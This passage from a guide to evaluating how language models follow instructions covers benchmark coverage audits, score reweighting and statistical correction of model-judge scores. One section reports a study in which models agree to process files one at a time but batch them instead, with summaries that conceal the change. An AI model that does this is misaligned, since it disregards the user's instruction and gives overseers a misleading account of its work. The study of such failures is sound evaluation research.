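On prompts that went from fail to pass, quality fell by 2.05 points with the checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. This comparison is less conclusive, because CALIF turned fewer failures into passes and may have succeeded mainly on easier constraints. With the checks alone, constraint satisfaction rose most and quality fell most on constraints about individual words, which were hardest for the original models.

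*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* offers a way to separate avoidable losses from necessary ones. It starts with a task that a model has solved and derives constraints from the successful answer. If that answer has 80 words and uses the word "therefore", for example, the new prompt can require both. The model then tries the task again with these constraints. The original answer already solves the task and meets the constraints, so if the model fails on the second attempt, it isn't because the constraints made the task impossible.

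## How much of what users ask the benchmarks cover

A model could give useful answers to every prompt in IFEval and still disappoint its users if they mostly ask for other things. An evaluator can check how well a benchmark covers real use by comparing its instructions with a sample of prompts that people sent.

### Auditing a benchmark

An audit of a benchmark's coverage starts with a random sample of conversations, ideally from the product the evaluator is testing. Two people, or a language model whose work people check, split each prompt into its request and its constraints and label each constraint by type, such as length or tone. They then do the same for the benchmark's prompts and compare how often each type occurs in the two sets.

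*WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) includes a user's prompt for a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted. The user wanted 16 lines, a mention of the puppy's black spots, and at least two lines of dialogue from his new family. The researchers' language model labelled the 16-line requirement as a constraint on length and the other two as constraints on what to include or avoid.

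Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, built a benchmark called RealInstruct from the first messages of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They removed code requests and non-English messages. From a hand-checked sample, they estimate that 30% of the remaining requests contain constraints. The other 70% contain none for IFEval to check, so only response quality matters there.

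GPT-4 then separated the constraints from the requests. The researchers reviewed 302 of these splits by hand and corrected 42.4% of them, so an audit that relies on unchecked splits could be badly wrong. The 302 prompts contain 1,055 constraints. The most common types and a few others are listed below.

| Type of constraint in RealInstruct | Share |
|---|---|
| Include something specific, such as both sides of an argument | 26.4% |
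| Do something for each item, such as three dishes per restaurant | 6.4% |
| Tone or writing style | 5.9% |
| Avoid something, such as hashtags | 5.3% |
| Formatting, such as a table | 3.7% |
| Number of items, such as ten slides | 3.2% |
| Number of words | 2.7% |
| Target audience | 2.4% |
| Rarer types grouped as "others" | 28.8% |

These prompts have 3.5 constraints on average, compared with about 1.5 in IFEval. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that 56.4% of IFEval prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. Adding constraints lowers prompt-level scores considerably. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 85% of prompts in IFEval's mix, 73% of prompts with three constraints and 66% of those with four.

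### How many real constraints a program could check

Ferraz and colleagues decided that program checks could not grade RealInstruct and used a model judge instead. Only 6.3% of RealInstruct's constraints, or about 66, match one of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never appear. Even if each of the 66 came from a different prompt, 78% of the 302 prompts would contain nothing that IFEval tests.

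A program could probably check more than 6.3% of the constraints, because programmers can write checks for other types. RealInstruct has 136 constraints, 13% of the total, on formatting, the number of items, the number of words, the language, the opening, forbidden words and repeated phrases. This is a rough estimate, because a program can't tell whether an introduction opens with a startling fact, as one user wanted, but can easily check for hashtags, which the table counts under things to avoid. The large group of "others" could also move the figure either way.

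People find many of these constraints hard to judge too. When two groups of crowd workers labelled whether answers met 982 of them, the kappa between the groups was only 0.44. Agreement was much higher in the studies of single constraints described earlier, partly because those studies often used trained raters and partly because users write vaguer constraints than benchmark authors do.

### Reweighting a score

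An evaluator who knows how often each type occurs in real use can recalculate a model's score:

reweighted score = sum over types of (share of real constraints × model's pass rate)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 constraints, of which 400 concern word count, 400 formatting, 100 content and 100 tone. The real shares below come from RealInstruct, counting only these four types. The pass rates are invented.

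| Type | Share of benchmark | Share of real constraints | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 40% | 7% | 95% | 75% |
| Formatting | 40% | 10% | 95% | 85% |
| Include something | 10% | 68% | 80% | 92% |
| Tone | 10% | 15% | 70% | 88% |
| **Score with benchmark shares** | | | **91%** | **82%** |
| **Score with real shares** | | | **81%** | **90%** |

Model A wins by nine points on the benchmark and loses by nine after reweighting, although neither model's answers have changed.

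Reweighting makes the score less precise, because over two-thirds of it depends on 100 content constraints. Model A's margin of error grows from about 1.7 points to 5.5. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of request that the benchmark leaves out. IFEval has no constraints on tone, so there is no pass rate to give more weight to, and the evaluator has to write new prompts.

Evaluators can weight each type of request by its share of all requests, or multiply that share by the harm a failure would do. The second weighting is reasonable when software reads the model's answers, since one broken table may then do more harm than ten slightly stiff emails.

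### What collections of real prompts leave out

WildIFEval is much larger than RealInstruct, with 7,523 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. Its prompts have 3.25 constraints on average. Like Ferraz and colleagues, Lior and colleagues found that users most often specify content, here meaning what to include, avoid or emphasise. But they kept only the 10% of prompts that a language model scored as most likely to contain constraints. Their data therefore leans towards prompts with obvious constraints and can't show how often users set constraints at all.

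Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, filtered more heavily. They extracted 1,446 constraints from Arena conversations and placed them in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They kept a constraint only if it suited most tasks, models usually broke it when nobody mentioned it, and three model judges usually agreed on whether an answer met it. They left out content constraints, the most common kind in the other two collections, partly because such constraints rarely apply to more than one topic.

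SEQUOR tests whether a model keeps obeying an instruction that the user gave many turns ago. With one constraint from the start, average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added constraints one at a time, up to three, it fell by 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, but its accuracy still fell by 40% in that harder setting. Errors by the model judge probably don't explain the decline. In a check on single-turn answers, the judge correctly labelled 98.8% of violations but only 88.3% of successes. Errors at those rates would lower scores on every turn and make the drop look slightly smaller.

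Few people talk to a chatbot for 50 turns. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports an average of 4.31 turns in its sample of real WildChat conversations. In ComplexIF's shorter conversations, length had no detectable effect. SEQUOR's result may therefore matter little to an evaluator whose users have short conversations, but it should concern the maker of a tutoring or companion app.

RealInstruct and WildIFEval use only the first message of each conversation, so they miss corrections and follow-up requests. Both also exclude coding, one of the main uses of language models. Their prompts date from 2023, and people may have become more demanding since then.

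An audit has to cover users' requests as well as their constraints. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of WildChat, gives examples of users asking for help with a profile, a legal document and a piece of fiction. All three conversations contained factual claims that needed checking, including one about customs in feudal Japan. A benchmark could match every constraint in such prompts without testing whether the model gets the facts right.

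### Instructions from system prompts and tools

Many of the instructions a model receives come from the company that built the chatbot rather than the user. The company puts them in the system prompt and expects the model to follow them throughout the conversation.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests instruction following with 1,645 dialogues for which experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. A model passes a dialogue only if its final answer meets every criterion in the rubric, as scored by a judge model.

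| Kind of dialogue | Dialogues | Average turns | Average criteria | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single complex prompt | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 86.9% |
| Instructions from earlier turns | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 73.9% |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 72.8% |

The dialogues with system prompts have more criteria, which makes them harder to pass. If failures were independent, the extra criteria would lower GPT-5's score from 86.9% to about 83%, so they explain less than a third of the gap. The number of criteria can't explain the low score on instructions from earlier turns, because those dialogues have the fewest criteria.

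People wrote the prompts in AdvancedIF, but He et al. kept only those that a model had failed, so the benchmark is not a sample of real use. Its scores are useful for comparing models but would underestimate how often the models succeed with ordinary users.

Failures to follow a system prompt matter in practice. *EduWild* (2026) collected 1,726 real conversations between adult learners and 217 chatbots that teachers had set up with their own instructions. In the 900 conversations analysed, the chatbots broke the teacher's workflow or boundaries more often than they gave incorrect content. A chatbot might explain a theorem correctly even though the teacher had told it to let the student try first. Neither a benchmark of factual questions nor an automated word-count check would detect this failure.

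AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, often receive much longer instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,717 tokens and 11.9 constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions or govern the use of a tool. The best model tested in 2025 followed fewer than 30% of the instructions completely. A model could score this low and still meet most of the constraints, because one that met each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would complete only about 29% of instructions with 11.9 constraints.

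### Standing rules in coding tools

A coding agent also reads rules that a team has saved in its project files, such as how to name a branch or when to run the tests. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) surveyed such files in public software projects and wrote a library of 642 rules. They spread some of these across the system prompts, project files, tool and skill descriptions, and user messages of 60 coding tasks. Twelve models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came up.

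Some of that compliance was coincidence. A model that always writes short answers will meet a 100-word limit even if it ignores the instruction. To identify such cases, Huang and colleagues ran tasks with the rule removed, recorded what models did by default, and supplemented these results with their own labels. All 12 models scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on the rules that went against default behaviour. An evaluator can apply the same test to any benchmark by running its prompts without their constraints and counting how many answers still pass.

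Programs alone decided only 13.3% of the verdicts. The rest involved a model judge. When the researchers tried a different judge on 116 verdicts, the two agreed 62.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.163. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, and the researchers warn against reading much into small differences in rank. The gap between expected and unexpected rules is more reliable, because it also appeared for every model in the verdicts that programs decided alone.

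### Instructions about how to do the work

Some instructions concern the method instead of the result. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open each file individually, without scripts. The assistant agrees but then processes all 50 files in a single batch, and its summary may look the same as if it had followed the instruction.

Shin surveyed 75 benchmarks and found none that measured whether a model had used the method its user requested. In 60 sessions with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, no model followed such an instruction under default conditions. When Shin removed the tool that allowed batch processing, compliance rose to about 75%. The models kept audit trails 97% of the time when told to, so they did follow some instructions about method. All six models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

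Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin argues mathematically that no reader, human or model, can reliably tell from text alone whether the model complied. This holds when both methods produce the same text, but sometimes the method affects the text. For example, if one file contains a planted error that is easy to miss in a batch, an answer that mentions the error is some evidence of careful reading.

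A log of the agent's actions is much better evidence, and a program can read it. To check the auditor's instruction, the program only needs to count 50 separate file openings and confirm that there was no batch call. Instructions that are impossible to grade from the answer can therefore be among the easiest to check if the evaluator saves the log. *Harness-IF* already uses such records for its rules about workflow.

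### Whether a narrow score predicts a broad one

A benchmark with poor coverage can still be useful if models that do well on it also do well on a wider range of tasks. Lior and colleagues report a Kendall's correlation of 0.90 between model rankings on WildIFEval and IFEval, which means the two benchmarks rank about 95% of model pairs in the same order. On this evidence, IFEval's artificial constraints are a good guide to how models handle real ones.

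But WildIFEval's correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, was even higher, at 0.96. MMLU doesn't test constraints on writing. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on nearly all tasks. The correlation may therefore show only that both benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones, which doesn't help an evaluator choose between two strong models.

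Two benchmarks can also rank models in the same order but show very different gaps between them. GPT-4 beat the small open model Mistral 7B on both IFEval and RealInstruct, but its lead was 19.2 points on IFEval (79.3% against 60.1%) and only 3.6 on RealInstruct (78.8% against 75.2%). A company deciding whether GPT-4 was worth its higher price would have drawn different conclusions from the two benchmarks.

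Training aimed at instruction following can break the relationship between IFEval scores and scores on broader tests. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) reports several models' scores on IFEval and on broader tests, including CFBench, which covers many kinds of constraint, and WritingBench, which consists of writing tasks.

| Model | IFEval | CFBench | WritingBench | AgentIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
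| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 66.1 |
| VERIF-8B | 87.1 | 41.0 | 50.8 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 65.0 | 75.5 | 58.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9 | 68.0 | 79.1 | 58.1 |
| SPAR-8B | 82.4 | 37.0 | 47.0 | 53.6 |

VERIF-8B and SPAR-8B are small models trained specifically to follow instructions. VERIF-8B beats GPT-4o on IFEval but trails it by about 24 points on both CFBench and WritingBench.

The full results include 14 models, not counting the versions that Ren and colleagues trained. IFEval puts 89% of model pairs in the same order as AgentIF and 79% in the same order as WritingBench. Thirteen of the 19 pairs on which IFEval and WritingBench disagree include VERIF-8B or SPAR-8B. Without those two models, the benchmarks agree on 91% of pairs.

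IFEval is a reasonable first filter for models from different developers, as long as nobody has trained them heavily on similar constraints. It is a much weaker guide to whether a developer's latest round of training helped.

None of these comparisons shows how well IFEval predicts human preferences, since the broader benchmarks are scored with model judges, code or fixed answers. An evaluator could test this by having people compare about ten models' answers to prompts from the audit, then checking whether the resulting ranking matches the IFEval ranking. The models should be close in quality, or the result will again show only that strong models beat weak ones.

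### Human evaluations select their prompts too

People can judge an answer to almost any prompt, but a human evaluation covers only the prompts that somebody chose for it. For its human-rated leaderboard, Scale AI had people write prompts in nine categories, including brainstorming and acting as a character. These categories are broader than IFEval's, but the company planned their proportions itself rather than basing them on how often users make such requests.

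Benchmarks built from real conversations can still misrepresent what users ask for. *WildBench*, which uses model judges with checklists, selected 1,024 challenging tasks from more than a million chat logs. Difficult prompts separate good models more efficiently, but selecting for them overstates how often users ask for difficult things. Volunteers on Arena supply their own prompts, but people who visit a site to compare chatbots may not ask for the same things as a bank's customers or a school's pupils.

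The best source of test prompts is usually a random sample from the product's own logs, taken with users' permission and with personal details removed. If the evaluator also wants harder prompts, it is better to keep them in a separate set and report two scores, because mixing them into the random sample would mean the average no longer measured the success rate for real users.

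## Combining human, model and program judgements within a budget

An evaluator can use programs to count words, a model judge to assess thousands of answers for tone or audience, and human raters to label a small random sample of those answers. The evaluator can then use the sample to estimate how often the model judge disagrees with people and to correct the model's score.

### Dividing the work

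Suppose an evaluator has one model's answers to 5,200 prompts like the one about inflation and can afford human labels for 200 of them. A label here is a final human verdict of pass or fail on one answer. The work could go as follows:

1. Split each prompt into its request and its constraints, and write a program check for every verifiable constraint.
2. Write a yes-or-no question for each semantic constraint, and one that asks whether the answer serves the request.
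3. Test the judge's instructions on a separate set of labelled answers and adjust them.
4. Run the programs and the judge on all 5,200 answers. An answer passes if it passes every check and every question.
5. Draw 200 answers at random and have raters answer the judge's questions without seeing its verdicts.
6. Use the 200 pairs of verdicts to correct the judge's pass rate on the other 5,000 answers.

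The question about the request catches replies like "config", which can pass every program check. The third step needs separate answers because a judge adjusted to fit the 200 would look more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even rewording the judge's prompt after glancing at a few disagreements has this effect.

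If only the overall verdict matters, raters can skip answers that failed a program check, and the evaluator can draw all 200 answers for human rating from those that passed. A 130-word explanation, for example, fails the inflation prompt on length whether or not a child would understand it. But to report how often the model writes suitably for the audience, the evaluator also needs human labels for some of the answers that failed.

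Extra model judges are a poor substitute for human raters. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) combined 32 models on three sets of language-inference questions. The models' mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Correcting the judge's score

The simplest correction is

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the 5,000 + (raters' pass rate on the 200 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

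If the judge passes 74% of the 5,000 answers and 75% of the sample of 200, while the raters pass 70% of that sample, the judge's pass rate on the sample is five points too high. The evaluator therefore subtracts five points from the judge's rate on the full set, which gives a corrected rate of 74 + (70 − 75), or 69%.

Statisticians have long used this method under the name of control variates, and a more recent version is called prediction-powered inference. Let Y be the human verdict on an answer (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), f the judge's verdict, n the number of labelled answers and N the number of others. Then

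estimate = mean of f over the N answers + mean of (Y − f) over the n answers

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. With thousands of judged answers the first term is tiny, so precision depends mostly on the second, which measures how much the difference between human and judge scores varies from answer to answer. An evaluator who subtracts the judge's bias but leaves out this term will report far too small a margin of error.

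*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is unbiased at any sample size, but only if the labelled answers are a random sample from the same model and mix of prompts as the others, and the same version of the judge grades both sets with the same instructions. If the evaluator sends raters only the answers that look doubtful, the correction will reflect only the judge's errors on those answers. The variance formula also assumes independent answers, so ten rewordings of one prompt provide less information than ten different prompts.

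### When a weak judge makes the estimate worse

Suppose raters would pass 70% of all the answers. With 200 human labels and no model judge, the standard error of the estimated pass rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points.

Now add a judge that agrees with the raters on 90% of answers and makes balanced errors, wrongly passing 5% and wrongly failing 5%. The difference Y − f is −1 for the wrong passes, 1 for the wrong fails and 0 for everything else, so its variance is 0.10. The standard error is

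√(0.21 / 5,000 + 0.10 / 200) = √(0.000042 + 0.000500) = 0.0233

or 2.3 points. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 387 human labels for the same precision.

If the judge agrees with the raters on only 70% of answers, with errors still balanced, the variance of the difference is 0.30:

√(0.21 / 5,000 + 0.30 / 200) = √(0.000042 + 0.001500) = 0.0393

At 3.9 points, this is worse than the human labels alone. Subtracting the judge's verdicts removes variation that the judge and the raters share, but adds variation from the judge's own mistakes. The human verdicts have a variance of 0.21, which falls to 0.10 after subtracting the better judge's verdicts and rises to 0.30 after subtracting the weaker judge's. In this example, a judge has to agree with the raters on about 80% of answers for the simple correction to help.

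Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repair this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = mean of Y over the n answers + λ × (mean of f over the N answers − mean of f over the n answers)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The most precise estimate comes from

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

The covariance, Cov(Y, f), measures how much the two sets of verdicts vary together. The share of answers passed by both the better judge and the raters is 65%, compared with the 49% (0.7 × 0.7) expected if their verdicts were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.16, so λ is 0.16 / (1.04 × 0.21), or 0.73. For the weaker judge, the covariance is 0.06 and λ is 0.27.

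The table adds a third case, in which the model passes more often. Each figure in brackets is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

| Pass rate | Agreement | Human labels alone | Simple correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 3.2 points (200) | 2.3 points (387) | 2.2 points (453) |
| 70% | 70% | 3.2 points (200) | 3.9 points (136) | 3.1 points (217) |
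| 90% | 90% | 2.1 points (200) | 2.3 points (174) | 1.9 points (247) |

With weighting, the poor judge does no harm, but it helps only as much as 17 extra labels would. The last row shows that 90% agreement is much less useful when the model rarely fails, because more of that agreement could be due to chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which studies a related correction, also finds the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half the answers are right. A corrected judge may therefore save few labels on the strongest models.

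The evaluator has to estimate the weight λ from the labels, and the estimate is unreliable with only a few. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model, and the free software that accompanies the paper reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

### What the correction has saved in practice

With the best weight, the value of the human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the human verdicts and the judge's:

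equivalent human labels = n / (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

For the better judge in the example, ρ² is 0.58, which gives the 453 labels in the table. Judging an unlimited number of further answers would raise the label count only to 477. Past a few thousand answers, the evaluator gains more from a better judge or more raters than from judging more answers.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, tried the method before model judges existed. They collected 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with automatic metrics, most of which counted words shared with a reference text. This reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%. Their formula for the variance separates two reasons:

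variance = (σ_f² × (1 − ρ²) + σ_a²) / n

Here σ_f² is the variation in average human opinion between answers, σ_a² is the variation among raters judging the same answer, and ρ is the metric's correlation with average opinion. A better metric reduces only the term containing σ_f². For the overall quality of summaries, the two variations were equal, so by this formula even a perfect metric could at most have halved the number of judgements. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the existing metrics would have saved about 30–41% of judgements if there had been no noise from the raters.

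Asking raters a better question can reduce that noise. When workers edited each summary until it read well, and the amount of editing served as the score, rater variation fell from 100% to 36% of the variation among summaries. But the price rose from about 15 to 40 cents per summary, and the amount of editing is not quite the same as overall quality. For instruction following, a precise question about one constraint may bring a similar improvement more cheaply.

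Language models have not always saved much more. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) estimated win rates from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Using GPT-4 as the judge saved 12.2% of the votes on average. A much smaller scoring model saved 8.3%, and 24.8% after they trained it on votes about other models. On another dataset, the trained version saved only 12.6%.

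A 12.2% saving would remove about 96 of the 783 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate. Those 96 would cost about $125 at FLASK's rate, but having the judge assess 5,000 extra pairs at GPT-4.1's price would offset $70 of that. With professionals like those in GDPval, the same comparisons would cost more than $8,000, so the method is most attractive when raters are expensive.

Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge when its ρ² is at least 0.4 and dropping it when its ρ² is below 0.2. The weaker judge in the worked example has a ρ² of 0.08, well below the 0.2 threshold.

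The correction can also prevent false findings. Arawjo had six older models, most of them small, score 860 student essays on four topics. Trained raters had found no significant difference between the topics. The models' average scores agreed well with human ratings (kappa = 0.66), yet a standard test on the raw scores found a highly significant difference (p = 0.0002). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another, and the large sample made these small biases look like a real effect. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The human labels alone would have prevented the false finding just as well, but adding the models' scores made the 30 labels as informative as about 47.

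### Matching the plan to the purpose

A team that tests a model every day during training mainly wants to know whether the score has moved. It can run program checks and a fixed model judge on the same prompts each time, without new human labels. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of automated judges, notes that manual labelling is too slow and inconsistent for this kind of continuous testing. A constant bias in the judge mostly cancels out when the team compares one day with the next.

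The judge's bias may change over time, especially if the team also trains the model to raise the judge's scores. Raters should label a new sample every few weeks and whenever the score jumps. With fifty labels, the team could detect only a large change in bias, because the standard error of the estimate is about 4.5 points even when the judge and raters agree on 90% of answers.

To compare two releases, the evaluator should give both the same prompts and have raters label both answers to each sampled prompt. The correction then applies to the difference between the two verdicts. The evaluator cannot safely use labels for one release to correct verdicts on the other, because the judge may make different mistakes on each.

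Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that an LLM judge can rank two models in the wrong order and that a correction can increase the error. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used one set of labels for both models put it 33.0 points behind. Separate labels and the weighted correction put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times its true lead. The judge's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With a judge that poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

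Leaderboards with many models often choose which pairs to show based on earlier votes. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site was less likely to show. They also weight the judge separately for each pair of models. In simulations, their method cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They proved that, unless the judge is perfect, the site must keep choosing some pairs at random. More precision would help, since in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

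A decision to deploy a model in a field such as medicine calls for qualified experts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the common practice of checking a judge against experts once, then discarding their ratings and relying on the judge alone. Kim treats the experts' ratings as the quantity to estimate and uses the judge only to reduce how many of them are needed. If ρ² is 0.7, for example, 65 expert reviews and 2,000 model verdicts give the same precision as 200 expert reviews. Reaching that precision takes at least 60 expert reviews, however many answers the judge grades.

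Experts should review more answers of the kinds that the judge grades badly. In another of Kim's examples, ρ² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 answers and 0.3 for the other half. The cheapest design uses 33 expert reviews for the first half and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. By the same formula, sampling both halves equally would take about 101. The saving is small, and the evaluator must weight the labels to correct for the unequal sampling.

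An average pass rate is not enough to decide whether a model meets a required standard, because it can hide rare but serious failures. If experts find no dangerous answers in a random sample of 200, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. They should also read every answer that the judge model flags as dangerous, and keep those results separate from the random sample. The evaluator should compare the lower end of the confidence interval with the required standard. A corrected pass rate of 92% with a standard error of 2 points does not establish a true rate of at least 90%, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 88%.

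### Errors that the correction cannot repair

The correction moves the judge's score towards the raters' verdicts, whether or not those verdicts are right. If raters have no time to check facts and wrongly pass an extra 5% of answers, the corrected score will be about five points too high. Running the judge on another 50,000 answers would narrow the margin of error but would not remove this bias.

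A corrected score also depends on which raters supply the labels. When the study of questions about children's stories was repeated, the new raters gave lower scores, so using their labels would have lowered the corrected score. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. The usual standard error accounts for chance in which answers the raters saw, but not for the choice of raters. To measure the effect of that choice, the evaluator can give the same sample to a second group and calculate a corrected score from each group's labels.

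The correction also can't make up for poor coverage, because it applies only to the prompts in the evaluation. If the evaluator treats the program checks as correct and never shows raters the answers that failed them, errors caused by a bug in the code will remain in the final score.

### What to record

Another team can repeat the evaluation only if the evaluator keeps the materials. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), or HEDS, provides a standard form for recording the human part. Each form describes one experiment, with one or more criteria, on one set of comparable systems. Its questions include how the researchers selected the outputs, who the raters were, what training they had, what they saw on the screen and how the researchers processed their responses. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can fill in most of the form before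 the study begins. Doing so also fixes the rules for excluding raters and settling disagreements in advance.

A combined evaluation needs some further records:

| What to keep | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, with its source and how it was sampled | Check coverage and test newer models |
| Every answer, with the model version and settings | Repeat the judging without generating new answers |
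| Each rater's verdicts, before any vote or average | Measure agreement and try other rules for disagreements |
| The raters' instructions, training and rating form | Repeat the study with new raters |
| The judge's exact version, prompt, settings and raw replies | Rerun the judge or compare it with a newer one |
| The checker code, its arguments and library versions | Find bugs and rescore the stored answers |
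| The list of labelled answers, the random seed and the analysis code | Recalculate the correction and its margin of error |

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, released each rater's data, its sampling and analysis scripts, and its random seeds. It also reported agreement between the judge and the raters with and without one worker whom its quality rule excluded. The exclusion made little difference, since kappa was 0.50 without that worker and 0.48 with them.
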